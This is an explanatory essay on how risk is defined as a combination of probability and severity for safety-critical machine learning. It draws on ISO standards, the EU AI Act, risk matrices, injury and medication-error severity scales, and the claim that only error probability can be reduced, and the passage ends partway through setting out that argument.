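# Risk as probability times severity in safety-critical machine learning, and whether severity can be reduced

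## What risk, harm and severity mean, and the claim that severity is fixed

In safety engineering, risk combines how likely a harm is with how severe it would be. Engineers apply this idea to aircraft, cars, nuclear reactors and medical devices. They now also apply it to machine learning, in which programs learn from examples to do tasks such as finding a pedestrian in a camera image or a tumour in an X-ray. Since risk has two factors, it seems possible to lower it by making the harm either less likely or less severe.

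One argument in the machine-learning literature is that in some fields, such as driving and medicine, risk can really be reduced only by making mistakes rarer. The reasoning is roughly that a machine-learning system can't change how badly a car injures the person it hits, or stop an untreated cancer from growing. If this is right, money and effort should go into the model's accuracy, but if it isn't, some of both should go into the things around the model, such as the car's speed or the doctor who checks the result.

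### Harm, hazard and risk

The standard vocabulary comes from a guide for people who write safety standards, published by the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and its counterpart for electrical technology, the IEC. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), usually called Guide 51, defines harm as injury to people or damage to health, property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm, such as a moving car or a wrong dose of a drug. A hazardous situation arises when people, property or the environment are exposed to a hazard. Risk is a "combination of the probability of occurrence of harm" and the severity of that harm.

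ISO's *Medical devices* (2019), the risk-management standard known as ISO 14971, has the same definition word for word. Nearly the same definition is now European law, as point 2 of the definitions in the EU's AI Act (European Commission, *Article 3*). All three texts use the word "combination" rather than "product", so the definition allows multiplying probability by severity but also allows other ways of combining them.

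"Risk" also has two other meanings that cause confusion. General AI standards define it as the effect of uncertainties on objectives, which suits a company weighing its business plans. ISO's *Medical devices* (2026), the final draft of a guide to applying ISO 14971 to machine learning, mentions that definition but keeps the one based on harm for healthcare. (ISO published the guide in June 2026; it does not cover devices that use large language models or other generative AI.) Machine-learning researchers often use "risk" to mean a model's average penalty over the cases it is given. "Expected loss" is a safer name for that quantity, because the penalty may have nothing to do with injury.

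Guide 51 also breaks the probability of harm into three parts: how much people are exposed to the hazard, whether a hazardous event occurs, and how far the harm can be avoided or limited. Limiting harm belongs under probability because it changes how likely the worse injury is. For example, if a driver brakes late and hits a pedestrian at 20 kilometres an hour instead of 50, most people would say the braking made the accident less severe, but in Guide 51 it made the worse injury less likely. The line between probability and severity is therefore partly a matter of convention, and two engineers can describe the same brake as lowering either one.

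ISO/IEC define safety as freedom from risk that is not tolerable, and what is tolerable depends on the context and on society's current values. A safe product can therefore still hurt someone occasionally. The risk that remains after designers have added safeguards is called residual risk, and ISO/IEC assume that every product has some. They advise against using "safe" as a descriptive adjective, so a standard should say "protective helmet" rather than "safety helmet", which sounds like a promise of safety.

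### Safety-critical systems and the models inside them

*Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report from the US National Academies, describes a system as safety-critical when its failure or malfunction can harm its users, the public or the environment, or have other catastrophic consequences. Its examples include anti-lock brakes, adaptive cruise control, ventilators, radiation therapy machines and software that helps with diagnosis. The label depends on the possible consequences of a failure, so it applies even to systems that rarely fail.

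A trained model is one component of a system. It takes in an image or a set of measurements and outputs a prediction. The system also includes the vehicle or device, its safeguards, its users and their procedures. The chapter *Safety*, in a Carnegie Mellon textbook on building software with machine learning, states that software by itself, including a model, cannot be unsafe, because a prediction hurts nobody until a machine or a person acts on it. Nobody can therefore establish safety by examining the model alone. The chapter advises engineers to treat every model as an unreliable component and to ask what happens when it is wrong.

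### From a model's error to harm

When a self-driving car's camera model fails to detect a pedestrian, the error is a false negative. A false positive would be a report of a pedestrian where there is none. The missed detection has not yet caused harm, and it may not, because the pedestrian may be standing on the pavement with no wish to cross, or a radar sensor may detect them.

The error becomes a hazardous situation if the pedestrian is in the car's path and the car is going too fast to stop without a timely warning. Even then, a collision need not follow, because the pedestrian may jump back or a human driver may brake. *Safety* gives a similar example of a delivery robot that moves too fast while failing to recognise pedestrians, a condition it describes as necessary but not sufficient for an accident. The chapter calls this condition the hazard, but in ISO's terms the hazard is the moving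 robot and the condition is closer to a hazardous situation. If the car does hit the pedestrian, the harm can range from a bruise to death.

Probability enters this chain at every link, and severity enters at the end, as a measure of how bad the injury is. An annex to ISO 14971 gives the links a compact notation, which the trade publication Outsourced Pharma (2021) explains for manufacturers. P1 is the probability that a hazardous situation occurs, P2 is the probability that the situation then leads to harm, and the probability of harm is

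P = P1 × P2.

A better pedestrian detector lowers P1. It does nothing for P2, the chance that a pedestrian whom the detector has missed gets hurt.

The medical chain is slower and involves more people. The model's error is a reassuring result for a patient who has a tumour, and the hazardous situation begins when someone relies on that result. A US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) order on software that helps doctors judge whether a lesion is cancerous (Federal Register, 2020) describes the possible harms from false negatives and false positives. A false negative can lead to an incorrect diagnosis and delay in managing the disease, while a false positive can lead to unnecessary scans, biopsies or treatment.

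A Johns Hopkins University study provides numbers for part of this chain. *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) reviews 24,427 screening mammograms from August 2024 to February 2025. A commercial AI tool had rated each one as low, intermediate or elevated risk, and a radiologist, who was free to disregard the rating, had decided whether to call the patient back. There were 205 cancers, including those found within a year of screening. The study's tables imply that the tool had rated 17 of them as low risk. The radiologists found nine of these and missed the other eight.

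The radiologists also missed ten cancers that the tool had rated higher. In seven of these, the tool had marked the wrong part of the breast. In the other three, it had marked the cancer, but the screening still came back negative. So the component can fail while the system succeeds, or the reverse. For all 18 cancers missed at screening, the median time from the negative result to diagnosis was 239 days. Eight were found as lumps that could be felt, nine on extra MRI scans of high-risk patients, and one by chance on a chest scan.

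These figures cover only the early links: how often the tool gave a low rating to a cancer (17 times in 205, about 8%) and how often such an error became a missed diagnosis (8 times in 17). The counts are small, and the radiologists could see the tool's rating as they read, so nine in seventeen is not a reliable estimate of how often doctors catch a machine's mistakes. The counts also depend on the definition of an error. If an error is a cancer that the tool failed to mark, whatever its overall rating, there were 30, and the radiologists found half of them. As for severity, Ambinder and colleagues measured the delay but not its effect on the patients. A delay of 239 days may matter little for a slow-growing tumour but a great deal for an aggressive one.

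The severity given an error is the average harm that follows a model's mistake, counting the mistakes that do no harm. For the mammography tool, it would cover all 17 low ratings, including the nine given to cancers that a radiologist caught at the same screening. The severity of a late cancer diagnosis is presumably larger, since it covers only the cases where the diagnosis was late.

### Safety as the reduction of risk and uncertainty

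The ISO definitions assume that someone can estimate how probable a harm is, which is often the hard part with machine learning. *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) proposed a definition of safety that accounts for this difficulty. Kush Varshney, a researcher at IBM, took the definition from earlier work on the principles of safety engineering.

In Varshney's definition, each outcome of a system has a cost that society can measure, sometimes with difficulty, and an unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost passes some threshold. A wrong medical diagnosis can be a safety matter, but a video service that picks the wrong compression level only annoys a viewer. Guide 51 has no such threshold, whereas Varshney also uses severity to decide which outcomes are safety matters.

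Varshney distinguishes risk from uncertainty. Risk is expected harm, which is the sum of each possible harm's severity multiplied by its probability. This sum can be calculated only when the probabilities are known. When they are unknown or only partly known, Varshney calls the situation uncertainty. Some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty.

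Uncertainty comes in two kinds. Aleatoric uncertainty is due to chance. For example, a child may or may not run out from behind a parked van, and no amount of study can determine which. Epistemic uncertainty comes from missing knowledge that someone could obtain in principle, even if doing so would be impractical. For example, engineers who never tested a pedestrian detector on people in wheelchairs do not know how often it misses them, but they could find out by testing it.

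Machine learning produces epistemic uncertainty when the training examples come from a different population than the one the model is used on. It also does so when the examples come from the right population but include almost none of its rare cases, because the model's predictions for those cases then depend on assumptions built into the learning method. Training a model to do well on average does not remove either problem. Varshney argues that harmful outcomes often occur in such rare and unexpected conditions.

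On this view, safety means reducing both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. In a longer treatment, *On the Safety of Machine Learning*, Varshney and Alemzadeh (2016) add that reducing uncertainty is an aim only above the threshold of harm, and that below it, doing well on average is enough. They also concede that a self-driving car or a surgical robot has so many possible outcomes that listing them all is close to impossible, let alone judging how bad each would be.

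Varshney summarizes safety as reducing the probability of expected harms and the possibility of unexpected ones. Both goals concern whether a harm happens. Severity enters into the threshold and the cost, but the summary does not list it as something to reduce.

### The fixed-severity claim

In *Towards Robust Training Datasets for Machine Learning with Ontologies*, Vonderhaar, Elvira and colleagues at Embry-Riddle Aeronautical University (2024) give a reason for not trying to reduce severity. The paper is mainly about how to check whether the training images for a model that detects emergency vehicles cover all the kinds of vehicle and image quality the model is likely to meet. The claim about severity is in the background section, which explains what safety means.

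They reason that risk depends on the probability of an event and the severity of the harm to the victim. In safety-critical domains, that harm can be serious injury, damage to someone's livelihood, or death. Because of the nature of these domains, they write, "there is little that can be changed about the severity of a mistake". They conclude that the model's probability of making a mistake must be as low as possible.

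This is the fixed-severity claim. The version that matters for design is usually stronger than the one Vonderhaar and colleagues give, and holds that severity cannot be changed, so only probability can be lowered. Their wording includes "little", which leaves room for some change in severity. They state the claim for safety-critical domains in general, though they study autonomous driving and mention medicine only in a passing example, an illness that goes untreated because of a false negative. The claim suits their project because a more complete set of training images is a natural way to make a model's mistakes rarer.

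General safety engineering treats severity as something that can be reduced. The National Academies describe safeguards as measures that reduce the probability of a harmful event, the severity of the harm, or both. The fixed-severity claim implies that in certain domains, safeguards can do little or nothing to reduce severity.

Yet in the same background section of the 2024 paper, Vonderhaar and colleagues say that a safe system must minimise risk, minimise epistemic uncertainty, and prevent severely harmful outcomes when something unexpected happens. They explain that the third requirement is needed because an unexpected event is likely sooner or later, however robust the model is. Their remedy is a "safe fail", meaning that the system stays in a safe state even after it has failed. In machine learning this is often a reject option, in which the model declines to answer when its confidence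 is too low and a person takes over. They acknowledge that a model can be confident and wrong, in which case it won't trigger the reject option, and that a driver who suddenly has to take the wheel may react too late.

The passage therefore states both that the severity of a mistake can hardly be changed and that a safe system must prevent unexpected events from causing severe harm. These claims may be compatible if "the severity of a mistake" has a narrow enough meaning. To test whether they are, and whether the facts of driving and medicine support the first claim, we start with how probability and severity combine.

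## How probability and severity are combined

Guide 51 and the EU's AI Act do not specify how to combine probability and severity. The most common choice is expected harm, the probability-weighted average of severity, which Varshney calls risk. Critics object that this average hides rare disasters and have proposed several alternatives. The choice matters a great deal when harms range from bruises to deaths but hardly matters when all harms are equally severe.

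### Expected harm

Gasiola, Cen and Zufall (2026), in *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act*, write the formula as

R = Σ P(E) · s(E),

where E is a possible outcome, P(E) is its probability and s(E) is its severity. The sum runs over all the outcomes, which must not overlap. The expected loss that engineers minimise when they train a model has the same form.

As a made-up example, suppose a self-driving car causes, on average, 45 bruises, four broken legs and one death per million trips, with never more than one injury on a trip. Suppose a bruise scores 1 on a severity scale, a broken leg 50 and a death 1,000. The expected harm is then 45 × 1 + 4 × 50 + 1 × 1,000 = 1,245 per million trips. Deaths account for about 80% of it.

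When severity varies continuously, as it does with the speed of an impact, an integral replaces the sum:

R = ∫ s · f(s) ds,

where f(s) is the probability density of severity s.

Multiplying the probability of any harm by the average severity of the harms that occur gives the same total. The car harms someone on 50 trips in a million, with an average severity of 24.9, and 50 × 24.9 is again 1,245.

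If every harm has the same severity c, the formula becomes R = c × P(harm). The design with the lowest probability of harm then also has the lowest risk, so engineers can ignore severity when comparing designs. This also holds if only the average severity is the same across designs. If the average differs, ranking designs by probability of harm can give a different order from ranking them by risk. Suppose a slower car harms people on 60 trips in a million, but with an average severity of 15. Its expected harm is 900 per million trips, so it is the safer car by this measure even though it harms people more often.

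Engineers can also split expected harm one step earlier, at the model's error instead of the collision. If every harm starts with an error, expected harm is the probability of an error times the severity given an error, which is the average harm per error with harmless errors counted as zero. If a radar detects half of the pedestrians the camera misses, regardless of how badly each would have been hurt, the average harm per error falls by half, even though no injury becomes milder. It is therefore harder to argue that the average harm per error is fixed than that the average injury per collision is fixed.

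### Per prediction, per trip or per year

A probability of harm needs a unit. Suppose a model has a one-in-a-million chance of causing harm each time it makes a prediction. If it makes a million predictions and they are independent, the chance of at least one harm is

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 0.63,

or about 63%. After three million predictions it is about 95%. A camera that takes ten images a second produces a million images in about 28 hours, so a rate that sounds tiny for one image may be unacceptable for a fleet of cars.

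Gasiola and colleagues use a weather forecast to show that a probability can mean different things. A 40% chance of rain could mean that it rains on 40% of such days, or that it will rain for about 40% of today, in which case some rain is nearly certain. Similarly, an AI system usually has a low chance of causing harm in any one interaction, but its chance of causing harm at least once during the year can be high. Their example is social media, where each post may affect a user's mental health only slightly, but the effects add up over many posts and users.

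The 63% figure assumes that errors are independent, which is unrealistic for a camera. If a model misses a pedestrian in one image, it will probably miss the same pedestrian in the next, because the two images are almost the same. The expected number of harms per million predictions is still one, but the chance of at least one harm is below 63% because the errors come in clusters.

Expected harm is easier to convert between units, since the figure for a million predictions is a million times the figure for one. The unit therefore doesn't affect a comparison between two designs, as long as both use the same one. It does affect a fixed limit, because "less than one in a million" is strict per year but very loose per image.

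### Two risks with the same product

A 1-in-10 chance of a harm that scores 1 and a 1-in-100,000 chance of a harm that scores 10,000 both have an expected harm of 0.1, so a rule based on expected harm treats them as equal.

Many people think risk isn't simply probability times severity. Kaplan and Garrick (1981), in *On The Quantitative Definition of Risk*, object that multiplying equates a rare, very damaging event with a frequent, mild one, which are "clearly not the same thing at all". Gasiola and colleagues call the same problem a blind spot, because a regulator who used only expected harm could put a possible catastrophe in the lowest risk class.

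If people take each risk 100 times, the first produces about ten minor harms, and rarely fewer than four or more than sixteen. The second has a 99.9% chance of producing no harm and a 0.1% chance of producing a disaster about a thousand times as large as the first risk's usual total. A hospital or an insurer can plan for ten minor injuries, but the disaster may overwhelm it. The small probability is also harder to check. A few hundred trials are enough to estimate a 1-in-10 chance fairly well, but a supposed 1-in-100,000 chance could be 1 in 10,000 without anyone noticing, which would make the expected harm ten times higher.

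Defenders of expected harm reply that aversion to catastrophe belongs in the severity scale. If a disaster that kills 10,000 people is more than 10,000 times as bad as one death, it should score more than 10,000. If it scores 50,000, for example, the second risk has an expected harm of 0.5 and the two risks are no longer equal. Anyone who still scores the disaster at 10,000 after counting everything that makes it worse has already accepted that the two risks are equally bad.

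I think this reply is largely right as a matter of logic, but it has a cost.

The scores no longer count injuries, and whoever sets them makes a value judgement that readers of the final figure can't see. Scoring outcomes this way also assumes that people care only about how bad each outcome is. Someone who objects to the gamble itself, and would accept a slightly worse average for more certainty, can't always express that preference through the scores.

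### Risk curves and worst cases

Kaplan and Garrick write that a risk analysis answers three questions: what can go wrong, how likely it is, and what the consequences would be. Each answer is a triplet of a scenario, its likelihood and its consequence. They proposed defining risk as the whole set of triplets instead of reducing it to one number, and they prefer to call it "probability *and* consequence" rather than "probability times consequence".

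To draw the set as a curve, an analyst sorts the scenarios by severity and adds up the probabilities from the worst one backwards. For the made-up car, this gives:

| Outcome | Severity | Trips per million | Trips per million with at least this severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bruise | 1 | 45 | 50 |
| Broken leg | 50 | 4 | 5 |
| Death | 1,000 | 1 | 1 |

Plotting the last column against severity gives the risk curve. The area under it is the expected harm, 1,245, but the curve also shows the one-in-a-million chance of a death. Because the probabilities are themselves uncertain, Kaplan and Garrick recommend a family of curves instead of a single one. They also add an "other" category for scenarios nobody has thought of. The analyst then has to give those scenarios a probability, though it may be little more than a guess.

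Paté-Cornell (2025), in *Quantitative Risk Analysis*, also describes risk by the probability distribution of the outcomes. Wilson, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation*, use hiring software to show what an average can miss. A common legal test treats hiring as unfair if one group's selection rate is below 80% of the highest group's rate. A wider spread around the same average ratio can raise the chance of an unfair result by more than 60% if that average is 0.85, but lowers the chance if it is 0.75. Spread would matter in the same way under any definition of safety that counts only outcomes above a threshold of severity, as Varshney's does.

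Engineers often lack the data for a full curve. Ladkin, in *The Notion of Security Risk*, explains that they want the expected loss but often can't work out how the loss is distributed across the possible outcomes. They therefore take the worst harm that a hazard could cause as its severity, and estimate how likely that harm is. This is cautious, but it can make severity look fixed. If hitting a pedestrian could be fatal at any realistic speed, driving more slowly doesn't change the severity score, and the benefit can show up only as a lower probability of death.

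Conditional value at risk, a measure from finance, lies between the average and the worst case. The analyst picks a level α, such as 99%. The value at risk, VaR_α, is the lowest severity that the outcome has at least a probability α of not exceeding. The conditional value at risk is then

CVaR_α = 1/(1 − α) × ∫ VaR_u du, taken from u = α to u = 1.

This is the average severity over the worst 1 − α of cases. At α = 0 it equals the expected harm, and as α approaches 1 it approaches the worst case. For the two risks with the same product, it gives:

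| Measure | 1-in-10 chance of 1 | 1-in-100,000 chance of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Expected harm | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CVaR, worst 10% of cases | 1 | 1 |
| CVaR, worst 1% | 1 | 10 |
| CVaR, worst 0.1% | 1 | 100 |
| CVaR, worst 0.001% | 1 | 10,000 |

The rare disaster looks no worse than the common mild harm at the 10% level and 10,000 times worse at the 0.001% level, so the comparison depends heavily on the choice of α. The measure also leaves out changes outside the tail, such as a large increase in minor injuries. And it depends on the rarest outcomes, which have the least data.

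If severity is constant, as the fixed-severity claim holds, none of these alternatives helps much in choosing between designs. The risk curve is then a single step whose height is the probability of harm. Expected harm ranks designs by that probability, and so does conditional value at risk, except that it gives the same value to all designs whose probability of harm is above 1 − α.

All of them also need probabilities, and Ladkin argues that these make little sense for deliberate attacks. An engineer can estimate how often a part fails, but not how often someone with the right skills will decide to sabotage it. Ladkin would instead combine severity with how far an attack could already get, rated on five levels from a weakness nobody knows about to malicious code already installed. Kaplan and Garrick would disagree, because they treat probability as a degree of belief, which they consider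 the only thing available to use when data are scarce.

### Risk matrices

Many organisations avoid exact numbers by using a risk matrix, a table with categories of frequency along one side and severity along the other. Each cell has a rating such as low, medium or high. Hospitals, armed forces and water suppliers use these tables because they are quick and need little data.

Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, showed that they can put risks in the wrong order. The simplest case is a table with two categories on each side. Suppose frequency and severity both run from 0 to 1, and anything from 0.5 up counts as high:

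| | Low severity | High severity |
|---|---|---|
| High frequency | Medium | High |
| Low frequency | Low | Medium |

A hazard with frequency 0.40 and severity 0.35 has an expected harm of 0.14, but the matrix rates it low. The matrix gives a medium rating to a hazard with frequency 0.10 and severity 0.65, whose expected harm is only 0.065. A manager who follows the matrix would therefore deal with the smaller risk first.

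These two hazards lie on the line frequency = 0.75 − severity. On that line, every hazard rated medium has a smaller expected harm than every hazard rated low, so using the ratings to choose between a medium and a low hazard is worse than choosing at random. Cox therefore calls matrices "worse than useless" when frequent harms tend to be mild and severe ones rare. That pattern is common in safety work, since people try hardest to prevent the worst harms. Cox also found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, sometimes under 10%.

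*Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) repeats an example from Cox's work in which one leak spills an ounce of fuel five times an hour and another spills ten pounds once a week. Under a US military standard, both would arguably get the top frequency rating, but the first would be rated a medium risk because its severity counts as negligible, while the second would be rated a high risk. Yet the first leak loses 52.5 pounds a week, more than five times as much as the second. Krisper also objects to multiplying category numbers. If "high" is 3 and "moderate" is 2, the numbers give only an order, so their product of 6 has no clear meaning.

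It is less clear how often this matters in practice. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) tested Cox's argument on 12 infections that people can catch from donated blood. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), as the argument requires, but the matrix still put the real infections in the right order, at least between categories. The study found misordered pairs only after adding hypothetical infections generated from a curve fitted to the data. It concluded that matrices should inform decisions but not drive them. The sample was small, and the severity scores were the researchers' own judgement.

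In their data, HIV has a severity score of 100,000 and a frequency of one in a million, for a product of 0.1. The TT virus, in the lowest severity category, has a score of 10 and a frequency of 0.3, for a product of 3. The TT virus is therefore 30 times the bigger risk by expected harm. If that ranking seems absurd, the problem could be the formula or the severity scores, and the data can't settle which.

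Two other weaknesses matter for machine learning. Vatanpour and colleagues quote a warning in an international standard that users can't add up the risks in a matrix, so they can't use it to tell when many low risks amount to a high one. A model that makes millions of predictions produces this situation. Broad categories can also hide reductions in severity. In the British health service's scale, the top category includes any incident leading to death, so a safeguard that cut the deaths from ten to one would not change the severity rating.

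### "Combination" in the EU AI Act

The AI Act bans some uses of AI, sets requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, and leaves most others alone. Much therefore depends on how to read its definition of risk, which is "the combination of the probability of an occurrence of harm and the severity of ...". Gasiola and colleagues set out several possible readings of "combination".

The simplest reading of the Act is that a system is high-risk if its expected harm is above some threshold. A second reading is a balancing analysis, which starts from expected harm but also weighs the benefits of the system's purpose, how much regulation would reduce the harm, and what regulation would cost companies and authorities. Expected harm alone doesn't explain, for example, why the Act bans systems that infer people's emotions at work but allows them for medical or safety reasons.

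Under the remaining readings, a regulator assesses one factor before the other. A severity-first regulator assesses how bad the harm could be and estimates the probability only for systems above a severity threshold. A probability-first regulator does the reverse. The order can change the result. With suitable thresholds, a severity-first regulator would examine a 1-in-100,000 chance of a disaster and drop a 1-in-10 chance of a mild harm, while a probability-first regulator would do the opposite.

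Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a severity-first approach, together with balancing. Their main evidence is that it bans some practices, such as most police use of live facial recognition in public places, regardless of how likely the harm is. The Act's list of high-risk uses also seems to be based on how serious the effects could be. Probability is considered afterwards, when a company may argue that its listed system poses no significant risk and so should not count as high-risk.

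The argument from the bans is weaker than it looks, because a regulator who used expected harm might also ban live facial recognition. It affects the privacy of everyone who walks past the camera, so the harm is close to certain. A ban on something very harmful but very unlikely would be a clearer test. The argument from the list is better, because the Act puts the burden on the company to show that a listed use is harmless.

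Medical devices and cars mostly reach the high-risk class by another route. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain that an AI system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, and an outside body must assess the product. This classification does not require calculating a probability. Only a few of the Act's articles apply directly to cars, which have their own approval rules.

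Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up text, shows that the Act's first major revision, in July 2026, left the definition of risk in Article 3(2) unchanged. The revision did delay the rules for high-risk AI. According to the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, the rules for the listed high-risk uses will apply from 2 December 2027, and those for AI in regulated products from 2 August 2028. They were previously due to apply from August 2026 and August 2027, respectively. The first bans have applied since February 2025.

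The Act gives no method for calculating risk and leaves much of the assessment to companies. Gasiola and colleagues warn that this invites "risk hacking", in which a company picks whichever interpretation makes its system look least risky. It could report the probability of harm per interaction instead of per year. It could also collect little data, observe no harm, and put the probability at zero, which makes the risk zero however severe the harm would be. They suggest requiring estimates under several interpretations, so that a company can't choose just one.

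Risk hacking is a prediction based on incentives, since the high-risk rules don't yet apply. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, national authorities will supervise companies' judgements about whether a system is meant for a high-risk use. But the guidelines aren't binding, and an authority challenging a company's probability estimate would still have to argue about which unit and method were right.

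## How severity is graded, and the argument that it cannot be reduced

Every method of combining probability and severity needs a grade for severity. Each field has its own scale, and the scales grade different things, such as injuries, types of accident or errors in giving a drug. Some of these grades are fixed by definition, while others depend on how engineers design the product, so the claim that severity can't be reduced can be true on one scale and false on another.

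### Four severity scales

Trauma doctors and crash researchers grade injuries with the Abbreviated Injury Scale (AIS), which dates from 1969 and belongs to the Association for the Advancement of Automotive Medicine (AAAM). AAAM's *About AIS* describes it as a consensus scale based on anatomy that grades each injury from 1 (minor) to 6 (maximal). The grade takes account of the threat to life, according to AAAM's *General AIS FAQs*. The guide *Injury Severity Scoring* says that the AIS isn't a comprehensive measure of severity and that its steps aren't equal. Losing a thumb, for example, rarely threatens a person's life but disables them permanently. Because the steps are unequal, two injuries of grade 2 aren't necessarily as bad as one of grade 4.

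Car engineers use ISO 26262, a standard for preventing harm from faults in a vehicle's electrical and electronic systems. It defines severity as an "estimate of the extent of harm to one or more individuals" in a potentially hazardous event, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) records. Harm here means injury to people, so damage to property doesn't count. The part of the standard that covers these ratings, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety — Part 3* (2018), is still current, though ISO plans to revise it. The US road-safety agency NHTSA, in a report on systems that keep a car in the centre of its lane, reproduces the four severity classes and one way of deriving them from the AIS:

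| Class | Description | AIS test |
|---|---|---|
| S0 | No injuries | Less than a 10% chance of any injury |
| S1 | Light and moderate injuries | More than a 10% chance of grades 1–6 |
| S2 | Severe and life-threatening injuries, survival probable | More than a 10% chance of grades 3–6 |
| S3 | Life-threatening injuries with survival uncertain, or fatal injuries | More than a 10% chance of grades 5–6 |

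This test makes the severity grade depend on a probability. A type of crash is in S3 whether its chance of causing a grade 5 or 6 injury is 60% or 11%. A redesign that cut the chance from 60% to 11% would save many lives without changing the class, while a further cut to 9% would move the crash to S2.

Makers of medical devices define their own severity levels under ISO 14971. The official guidance to that standard, which India adopted unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Medical Devices — Guidance on the Application of ISO 14971* (2023), gives examples with three and five levels. The five levels are negligible (temporary discomfort), minor (a temporary injury that needs no treatment), serious (an injury that needs medical or surgical treatment), critical (permanent impairment) and catastrophic (death). Manufacturers should keep probability out of these levels, whereas the 10% test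 for cars includes it.

The Johner Institute, a consultancy for device makers, gives cases that are hard to grade. One patient ends up with a permanently stiff knee, while another is briefly in danger of dying but recovers fully in intensive care. Which harm is worse depends on whether severity means the worst moment, the duration or some total of the two. It is also unclear whether losing two months of life is worse for a patient with six months left than for one with ten years left.

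Hospitals can grade medication errors with an index from a US body, the National Coordinating Council for Medication Error Reporting and Prevention (NCC MERP), which last revised it in October 2022. The index runs from A to I. Category A is for circumstances that could cause an error. *NCC MERP Definition of medication error severity* defines B as an error that never reached the patient, C as one that reached the patient without harm, and D as one that required extra monitoring. Categories E and F cover temporary harm, G covers permanent harm, and H covers errors after which the patient needed life support. Category I covers errors that caused or may have contributed to a patient's death (NCC MERP, 2022).

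The medication index classifies errors, including those that hurt nobody. If a hospital's staff reported every error and gave each category a numerical score, the hospital could directly calculate severity given an error. The AIS can't provide that figure because it has no entry for cases in which nobody got hurt.

### How reliable the grades are

*Interrater agreement with a standard scheme for classifying medication errors* (2007) tested how consistently people use the medication index. The organisers wrote to all 550 contacts of a medication-error database, and 101 people completed the survey, each grading 27 written scenarios. The analysts measured agreement using Cohen's kappa, which is 0 when raters agree only as often as they would by chance and 1 when they always agree. Kappa was 0.61, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.81, and it rose to 0.74 after they merged the nine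 categories into six. Some participants had a paper or computer algorithm to guide them, but this made no difference to agreement.

That is fairly good agreement, but fewer than one in five of the people invited took part, and all of them already had some connection with an error database. They also graded past errors, whereas a car engineer has to predict how bad an accident would be, which is probably harder.

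In *Towards Increased Reliability by Objectification of Hazard Analysis and Risk Assessment (HARA)*, Khastgir, Birrell and colleagues (2017) argue that hazard ratings under ISO 26262 depend on each expert's mental model, so they vary between experts and for the same expert at different times. The standard provides sample tables but no full method. A table in a companion document relates severity to speed and type of collision, but they consider it incomplete. They gave safety experts at a workshop a set of written rules for rating hazards and report that this reduced the variation, though some of the variation would return if the rules left room for interpretation.

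Khastgir and colleagues note that companies also have a reason to rate low, because a high overall rating makes development more expensive. *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development* (Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke, 2020) points out that the standard pushes ratings up, because it requires engineers to choose the higher class whenever they have reasonable doubt. This is sensible for safety, but it means that a top rating doesn't always show that a milder outcome is impossible.

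Tests of AI systems often don't grade severity. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 AI safety benchmarks, which are standard sets of tests for harmful behaviour. In 166 of them, the main or only result was a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguished levels of severity, and 14 of those justified the levels with earlier research, industry standards or policies on the use of AI. The other 22 relied on the designers' own judgement or on labels from a language model, or gave no reason. Yu and colleagues classified the benchmarks by hand and describe their counts as indicative.

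A benchmark that counts every failure equally can't detect a change that makes failures less harmful, so in effect it treats severity as fixed. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark that does weight failures by severity, which tests how chatbots respond to teenagers with mental-health problems. They graded the seriousness of each situation from 0 to 3, then consulted experts to turn the grades into weights of 0, 0.1, 0.4 and 1. A poor response in a grade 3 situation therefore counts as much as ten equally poor responses at grade 1. Other experts might choose different weights, but anyone can see these and dispute them.

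### Three meanings of "severity"

The scales suggest three things that people can mean by the severity of a mistake.

One sense of severity is the outcome grade, which is how bad a harm is once it has happened. A death gets the same grade even if the car had a better camera or was moving more slowly. Severity in this sense is fixed, but only because the scale defines it that way.

Engineers also give a dangerous event a hazard rating before they count the safeguards. Under ISO 26262, as Schranner and colleagues explain, they assess a vehicle function without its internal safety mechanisms. The rating determines how dependable the safeguards must be, so a team that counted them first could use a safeguard to justify a lower standard for that same safeguard. A safeguard added later therefore leaves the rating unchanged, however well it works.

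In medicine, by contrast, *Risk management for medical devices and the new BS EN ISO 14971* (van Vroonhoven, 2022), a white paper for the British standards body BSI, discourages manufacturers from estimating the theoretical risk of a device without a safeguard that is always part of it. A rating that leaves out safeguards therefore reflects a convention of some industries rather than a fact about the danger.

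The third meaning is the severity given an error. It counts errors that do no harm, so it depends on everything that happens between the error and any injury.

An example in the ISO 14971 guidance shows how the three can come apart. A wire inside a medical device has lost its insulation and carries 220 volts, and a user removes the cover. The guidance puts the chance of discomfort at 10%, of a burn at 1% and of death at 0.1%. If discomfort scores 1, a burn 50 and death 1,000 (made-up scores), the average harm per exposure is

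0.10 × 1 + 0.01 × 50 + 0.001 × 1,000 = 1.6.

Now suppose the maker adds a switch that cuts the power when the cover comes off, and the switch works nine times in ten. The average falls to 0.16, but death still scores 1,000, and a hazard rating that ignores safeguards doesn't change. If the maker instead lowers the voltage until the device can cause only discomfort, the average falls to 0.1. The hazard rating also falls, because the device itself is less dangerous, but the outcome grade for death is still 1,000.

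### The argument and its best support

The argument for concentrating on accuracy has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Risk depends on the probability of harm and on its severity.
2. The domain sets the severity of a mistake.
3. The designer of a model controls only how often it makes mistakes.
4. Therefore the designer must make mistakes as rare as possible.

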